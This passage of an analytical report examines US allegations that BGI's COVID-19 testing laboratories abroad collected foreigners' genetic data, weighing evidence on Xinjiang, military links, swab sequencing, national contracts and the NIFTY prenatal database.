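Moreau's comparison of two research collections also counts against the slogan. The UK Biobank and the China Kadoorie Biobank each recruited about half a million adults and followed their health for years. In a rough search of a database of scientific papers, Moreau found 16,446 on the British collection and 551 on the Chinese one, though some of the 551 were about a Palestinian university also called Kadoorie. He thinks China's limits on sharing genetic data, which make the Chinese collection harder to use, may be a key reason for the gap. Chinese scientists are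 among the heaviest users of the British data, so You was right that data flows one way, but much of that flow is legal.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, brought these worries into AI policy. Its interim report in October 2020 warned that BGI might be gathering DNA from around the world for the Chinese state, "wittingly or unwittingly", and urged the US government to speak more aggressively in public about the company. Its final report in 2021, in the chapter *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, argued that the genomic data at places like BGI, combined with China's national effort in AI, would make China "a formidable competitor in the bio realm".

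The commission's evidence on COVID-19 was thin. In a note to the chapter, the commission wrote that BGI's testing business "potentially provides access to large international genetic data sets", citing the number of kits and laboratories BGI had supplied. Those figures measure sales, and the commission did not explain how BGI would get the samples back. NTD then dropped the "potentially" and reported that the kits had given BGI access to massive genetic data sets.

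The broader fear of losing the lead has proved better founded. CSET's *China and Medical AI* describes access to large amounts of good biological data as a limiting factor for progress in medical AI. By 2026, according to Moreau, China ranked second only to the US in biological and health research, though it still lagged in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology. He attributes the rise mainly to research funding. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology reported a 400-fold increase in China's spending on biopharmaceutical research over a decade, which is large enough to explain most of the rise without samples from foreign COVID-19 tests.

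### Xinjiang

Officials said DNA was already being misused in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government has detained more than a million members of Muslim minorities. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the authorities ran a programme there that collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65 and linked the data to their identity numbers in a searchable database.

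There is direct evidence of BGI's involvement in Xinjiang. In June, Axios' *Chinese coronavirus test maker agreed to build a Xinjiang gene bank* (2020) reported the company's plans in the region. In July the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to two BGI subsidiaries, citing genetic analysis that furthered the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities. BGI disputed the allegations. In 2026 Moreau wrote that he had confirmed that a BGI subsidiary, Forensic Genomics International, was involved in DNA profiling in Xinjiang. He added that it did not appear to be among the top suppliers, and that two American companies, Thermo Fisher Scientific and Promega, seemed at least as important.

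Edward You told CBS News that the sanctions should serve as a warning of what could happen if Americans' data got out. But the comparison is limited, because police in Xinjiang could force people to give samples, match the samples to identity cards and detain whomever they liked, and China has no such power over a patient in Nevada. The danger is more realistic for Uyghur exiles, because their DNA can identify relatives who stayed behind, whom the police can reach. Even so, Moreau, who has studied Chinese police databases, has seen no substantial evidence that the authorities have been collecting foreigners' DNA profiles for policing or mass surveillance.

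### The military links

Evanina also accused BGI of ties to China's "military apparatus". The day before *60 Minutes* broadcast his interview, Reuters published a review of more than 40 public documents on BGI's work with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). BGI and military institutions jointly held a dozen patents, including one for a test kit that could detect coronaviruses. BGI's founders had co-written a study of altitude sickness in monkeys, which the PLA funded as a key military project. Four BGI researchers had also held posts at the National University of Defence Technology, whose supercomputer BGI used.

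BGI replied that the collaborations were academic, that it used the supercomputer commercially, and that its COVID-19 kit did not use the jointly patented method. Reuters wrote that the documents "neither contradict nor support" the American suspicion about foreign genetic data.

Moreau later searched the scientific literature and found that 25 of 6,935 papers involving BGI, about 0.4 percent, had PLA co-authors. Most were ordinary medical research with military hospitals. Only two concerned him, both on adaptation to high altitude, because Chinese soldiers in Tibet suffer from mountain sickness. He also saw little significance in the supercomputer, since American companies can use machines at national laboratories that do nuclear weapons research.

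The two findings are compatible. Reuters looked for links between BGI and the military and found substantial ones, including patents and joint posts that a count of papers would miss. Moreau measured how much of BGI's published research involved the military and found very little. His count is good evidence against the view that BGI is an arm of the PLA, but it cannot show that the few joint projects were unimportant. Neither finding connects the military to swabs from foreign patients.

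### Critics of both sides

Some specialists took the problem seriously without accepting the officials' account of it. Abigail Coplin, a sociologist at Vassar College who studies Chinese biotechnology, told The Wire China that there was reason not to transfer Americans' genetic data to BGI in bulk, though not because she expected the company to do anything "nefarious" with it. Her reason was that the American population is unusually diverse, so a company with its data would be hard to compete with in precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes. This resembles You's economic worry but does not involve espionage. That concern applies strongly to BGI's sequencing services, but it applies to a COVID-19 laboratory only if the laboratory later does other work.

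Kania thought BGI's military collaborations were a reasonable concern, but she was less worried about the company than about the lack of a coherent American framework for protecting genetic data. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center conceded much of this in its fact sheet, acknowledging that the US has fewer safeguards on health data than other nations and that these focus on privacy rather than national security.

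The Center for Genetics and Society agreed that the threats to privacy and security were real, but complained in Biopolitical Times that *60 Minutes* had used China to distract viewers from "dangers closer to home", such as American companies that profit from their customers' DNA. It also noted that China had used American equipment, including Thermo Fisher's, to collect and analyse DNA.

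## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

Evanina could not say whether a COVID-19 test would give BGI, or anyone else, a patient's DNA. The evidence answers that question fairly clearly, but it is less complete on who kept the samples, whether any data went to China, and what happened to the laboratories.

### One swab in three laboratories

In April 2020 Maryland had a deal with BGI for 1,000 test kits, according to *Israel Renegotiates COVID-19 Testing Lab Deal With China* (2020), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security institute in Washington. The FDA allowed only certified American laboratories to run the test, so a swab taken at a Maryland clinic would be tested at a local laboratory and not sent to BGI.

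The PCR machine measures the test's two colours once in each of 40 cycles. The patient's result is therefore 80 brightness readings, plus the name or code staff entered for the sample. BGI Genomics offers to help laboratories that have trouble setting the brightness threshold, so a file of these readings could conceivably reach Shenzhen, but nobody could recover a genome from it. After the test, staff seal the used plate in a bag and sterilise it.

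The fluid left over in the swab tube is more revealing. *Deconvoluting complex correlates of COVID-19 severity with a multi-omic pandemic tracking strategy* describes how Stanford researchers sequenced both the patients' genomes and the virus from the leftover fluid of 1,327 swabs. The university's hospitals had taken the swabs from 1,049 people for ordinary COVID-19 tests between March and July 2020. On average, the researchers read each position in a patient's genome about 2.6 times, where a medical laboratory would usually aim for about 30. If the reads had fallen at random, roughly 8 percent of positions would have gone unread in an average sample. The yield also varied widely between samples. The researchers filled the gaps statistically, using patterns of variants that people tend to inherit together.

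A genome assembled this way is unreliable for detecting rare mutations, but it is good enough for studying common variants and usually for identifying a person. A laboratory that sets out to read a person's DNA from a nasal swab can therefore do so. The Stanford team also had each patient's hospital record, which a testing company would not automatically get.

If the same swab goes to a Fire-Eye laboratory run by local staff, robots prepare the sample and a PCR machine produces the same 80 readings. The laboratory generates no more human genomic data than before, but it has many more leftover tubes, perhaps 10,000 a day. Somebody would have to take those tubes to a sequencer to obtain genomes from them. A health ministry worried about this laboratory should pay more attention to how it stores and disposes of samples than to its robots.

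The third laboratory has a sequencer connected to outside servers. If the staff sequence everything in the tube rather than only the virus, the files will include the patient's DNA, and whoever controls the servers may be able to copy them. Reuters found that a BGI executive had described storing "staggering volumes" of the company's own sequencing data on Huawei's systems. Huawei replied that only the users of its technology decide who may share the data. The executive's remark does not show that any Fire-Eye customer had connected its sequencer to outside servers.

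Even the third laboratory could not have sequenced everyone's genome. MGI's largest sequencer could process 128 samples per run when sequencing all the genetic material in each one, so one day's 10,000 swabs would have needed 79 runs. The laboratory could more realistically have sequenced a chosen group, such as a few hundred patients with severe disease.

US officials worried more about full-service laboratories than about kits, according to an NPR report that KPBS carried. An inspector could determine the risk a particular laboratory posed by checking whether it had a sequencer, how staff prepared the samples and where the files went.

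### Who held the samples and the data

Israel changed its contract over this question. On 30 March 2020 it announced plans for a testing laboratory involving BGI and MyHeritage, an Israeli genealogy company. BGI was to send machines and 25 experts to train the staff. Then the health fund Clalit reportedly refused to take part. The Times of Israel's *HMO won't work with Chinese firm on virus tests* relays a Channel 12 report that Clalit's chief executive, Johanan Locker, feared BGI and the Chinese government could access information on the fund's 4.9 million members, including their DNA. According to the same report, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had personally tried to save the deal. Clalit declined to comment when Bloomberg asked.

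According to FDD, Israel froze the deal on 12 April and by 17 April was ready to proceed on new terms. BGI would supply the equipment, and Israeli companies chosen by the health ministry would perform all the tests. A ministry official told Bloomberg that BGI would have no access to results or raw data. The contract is not public, but the reported change addressed the right problem, since whoever runs the laboratory has the samples. It also suggests that a customer could bargain with BGI during a shortage.

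Sweden's Karolinska Institute did have a sequencer. Lars Engstrand, who led the work there, had said in a presentation on BGI's website that he hoped to use it to find a human genotype more susceptible to the disease. That would mean sequencing patients as well as the virus. When Reuters asked whether the Chinese government might collect the data, he called it "a very relevant question" and said that the institute's IT security staff had examined the collaboration. He said the institute would not send sequence data to any outside computer or use cloud storage for such sensitive material. He was no longer sure that it would sequence human genomes at all.

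In the Emirates, G42 told Bloomberg that BGI would not have "access to the laboratory data" and that "strict protocols" protected it. G42 did not describe the protocols. This assurance is weaker than Engstrand's, partly because it gives outsiders nothing to check and partly because G42 was BGI's business partner. The assurance also covered only the COVID-19 laboratory. BGI and G42 were already working together on Abu Dhabi's population genome programme, which was a much more direct route to Emirati genomes than COVID-19 swabs.

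Jelena Begovic, who coordinated the first of Serbia's two Fire-Eye laboratories, made the remark that critics of BGI can most easily quote. She told Reuters in May 2020 that information was sometimes more valuable than gold, and that "this is also a source of information for them regarding this region." She also said that sequencers would help researchers link the virus's genetic information with the patient's, and she expected the laboratories to support further cooperation with BGI.

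Begovic did not say what information BGI would receive, and she may have meant virus sequences or research findings rather than files on individual patients. But she plainly expected BGI to learn something from its machines, whereas BGI described itself roughly as a supplier that would deliver them and learn nothing.

Serbian officials were more definite in December 2022, when they told RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, that all data from Belgrade's new genome centre stayed in a government data centre in the Serbian city of Kragujevac. BGI said it had no access to the data and no agreement with the genome centre to share it. These statements concern the later genome centre, so they do not show what Begovic meant two years earlier.

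All four accounts come from BGI, its customers or officials who had approved the deals. They may still be true, and a hospital that keeps its own samples has good reasons to protect them. But only the contracts and an independent check of the laboratories' network connections could show that the arrangements worked as described.

### Whether data reached China

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Links in Healthcare and Biotechnology* (2020) makes the most direct claim that the laboratories passed on genetic data. The commission wrote that BGI's laboratories abroad "are providing Chinese researchers with heterogeneous genetic data" to serve China's ambitions in biotechnology. It cited no source for that sentence. The sentence before it, which gives BGI's count of the laboratories, cites only the Reuters investigation of August 2020.

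The Reuters article does not show genetic data going from the Fire-Eye laboratories to Chinese researchers. It quoted an unnamed senior American official on the risk that China could harvest genetic information, and it reported "no evidence that BGI is violating patient privacy protections where these apply". The qualifier "where these apply" matters because some countries have weak protections, and data can leave them without anyone breaking a rule.

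The National Counterintelligence and Security Center then repeated the claim in its 2021 fact sheet, citing the commission's page and changing "genetic data" to "healthcare data". A reader could easily mistake this for an intelligence agency's confirmation. The centre may have known more than it could publish, but its public citation leads back to an unsourced sentence.

BGI's efforts to collect virus data and patient samples were a more concrete reason for suspicion. The company had set up a platform for virus data, the Global Initiative on Open-source Genomics, with a website it shared with the China National GeneBank. The site invited scientists abroad to submit virus genomes with the patient's age, sex and location, and to publish the genomes through the GeneBank first. In return, BGI offered sequencing services and "considerable support" with the cost of kits and chemicals. According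 to Reuters, BGI was also calling for samples from patients who had tested positive.

This channel from foreign laboratories to Shenzhen was deliberate but open, and scientists everywhere were sharing virus genomes. The samples were more sensitive because, as the Stanford work demonstrates, a sample sent away for virus sequencing can also yield the patient's genome. BGI told Reuters that it had received no patient samples under the programme and that laboratories had done the sequencing locally. If so, the channel carried virus data and a few personal details.

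BGI was also studying patients' own genomes. About a dozen of its researchers sequenced the genomes of more than 300 COVID-19 patients at a hospital in Shenzhen to look for inherited reasons why some became much sicker than others. One of the government-designated laboratories at BGI's headquarters supported the work. The researchers wrote that they and others were "continuing to recruit patients and data in China and around the world", and that it would be important to study infected people without symptoms as countries adopted rapid tests.

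That is the nearest thing to a documented link between foreign testing and BGI's interest in human genomic data. BGI had a scientific reason to want such people's DNA, and mass testing can find them. The research question was also legitimate, and the Karolinska Institute and Stanford were studying it too. BGI said that its genome research was separate from the tests it supplied to other countries. The 300 patients were in a Chinese hospital, so their genomes are not evidence that a Fire-Eye laboratory sent anyone's DNA from abroad. Consent forms and shipping records from the foreign part of the recruitment would show whether the genome research used samples from foreign testing.

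The best evidence that foreigners' genetic records reached mainland China concerns BGI's NIFTY prenatal test, not its Fire-Eye laboratories. NIFTY has to read DNA because it looks for chromosomal disorders in a fetus, and BGI has sold millions of the tests. Moreau reproduced photographs, taken in May 2017, of an electronic display at the China National GeneBank in Shenzhen. The display listed 1.99 million samples in the "Global NIFTY" database and 1.77 million in the Chinese one. About 220,000 samples came from outside China if the global figure included the Chinese samples, and nearly two million if it did not. Moreau concluded that researchers in mainland China very probably had access to foreign customers' DNA profiles at the time.

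The display of totals in Shenzhen suggests that BGI kept at least some of the foreign data there, but it does not prove that anyone there could open an individual record. Keeping the data in Shenzhen would not necessarily have broken a promise either. BGI says that it obtains signed consent and destroys overseas samples and data after five years, and Reuters found no violation of privacy agreements or data rules when it investigated the prenatal tests in 2021.

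European regulators followed up that investigation. By the end of 2022, Estonia's regulator had found that a local company stored its test data within the European Economic Area, and had stopped monitoring the company after it corrected its privacy policy. Slovenia's regulator was still investigating whether another company had processed genetic data without a legal basis and misled its customers. In Germany, a company had agreed to send no samples to BGI's Hong Kong laboratory until an inquiry ended.

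The prenatal tests make the fears about BGI more credible, but they are a poor model for the COVID-19 laboratories. Customers of BGI's sequencing services send their samples to one of its own laboratories and get data back, whereas a Fire-Eye customer usually kept both the samples and the data.

The lack of evidence is less reassuring for BGI's own laboratories than for those run by local staff. Moreau argues that if BGI secretly copied data inside one of its own laboratories, even an outside auditor might find it extremely difficult to detect. Clinics' contracts require BGI to delete their data, but this deters little if nobody can detect a breach. Stealing data from a laboratory run by local staff would require an insider, a remote connection or a visit from a technician. Raw sequencing files are large enough that a careful IT department could notice someone transferring them out. A list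 of the places where each person's genome differs from a standard one is far smaller, so its transfer would be easier to miss.

In September 2023, US officials still did not know whether genetic data from the Fire-Eye laboratories ended up with China's military or intelligence services. They told the Washington Post that they had "limited insight" into how BGI handled DNA data from abroad. The Post's investigation of the laboratories, published on 21 September, also reported no public evidence that Chinese companies had used foreign DNA for anything but scientific research. CSET's *China's quest for human genetic data* (2023) records the investigation's publication, and Slashdot's *China's Quest for Human Genetic Data* reproduces much of the text.

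This admission matters because the officials had every reason to look for evidence and better means of finding it than a journalist or an academic. They said they could not see much, so it is weak evidence that nothing happened. But it is good evidence that the government was not keeping proof secret when it made its earlier claims, unless the officials who spoke to the Post did not know of that proof.

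### What became of the laboratories

The prediction that the laboratories would outlast the pandemic has held up better, at least in some countries. BGI had been open about its plan to reuse them for precision medicine. In July 2020 BGI Genomics asked investors for $293 million. According to Reuters, it told them the money would help it collect as much patient information as it could, including genomes, daily habits and surroundings. That made it reasonable for foreign officials to take an interest in its data plans, although any precision medicine firm needs data of this kind.

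Serbia followed the predicted path almost step by step. When the first laboratory opened, Prime Minister Ana Brnabic said it would let Serbia begin talks with BGI on an advanced institute for precision medicine and genetics. The Center for Genome Sequencing and Bioinformatics opened in Belgrade in December 2021, under a state research institute, to bring BGI and Serbian researchers together. The center's work came to include BGI's prenatal tests. In November 2022 Brnabic and BGI announced that the company would have a central role in BIO4, a $200 million biotechnology campus planned for the capital.

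A donated COVID-19 laboratory in Serbia led, within three years, to a partnership to sequence human DNA. But the Serbian government wanted that partnership from the start and said so when the laboratory opened. Serbia also already had close ties with Beijing, which had invested heavily there. The laboratory probably made the later projects quicker and easier, but it is less certain that they depended on it.

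The Post found Fire-Eye laboratories in more than 20 countries and reported that several, like Belgrade's, had become permanent genetic-testing centres. Those are a small share of the 90 or more that BGI says it set up. A donation also didn't necessarily shut out competitors. Ethiopia had agreed to take BGI equipment for a genomics laboratory in October 2019, before the pandemic, and a few months later Illumina, BGI's American rival, gave sequencers to ten African countries. Testing the foothold argument properly would mean following every laboratory, including those that closed or went back to routine work, and comparing each host country's later purchases with those of similar countries that never had a Fire-Eye laboratory.

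A patent dispute unrelated to spying would have hindered the plan in the United States. In June 2020 a federal court temporarily banned BGI from selling or promoting its sequencers there because Illumina had accused it of copying patented technology, which BGI denied. A state that had accepted BGI's offer that spring might have received the robots and test kits but had to wait for the sequencers.

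The US government has given other reasons for its later measures against BGI. In October 2022, the Pentagon added BGI and 12 other companies to its list of Chinese military companies over suspected links to China's armed forces. It said it wanted to counter China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of using civilian technology for military ends, and did not cite COVID-19 testing.
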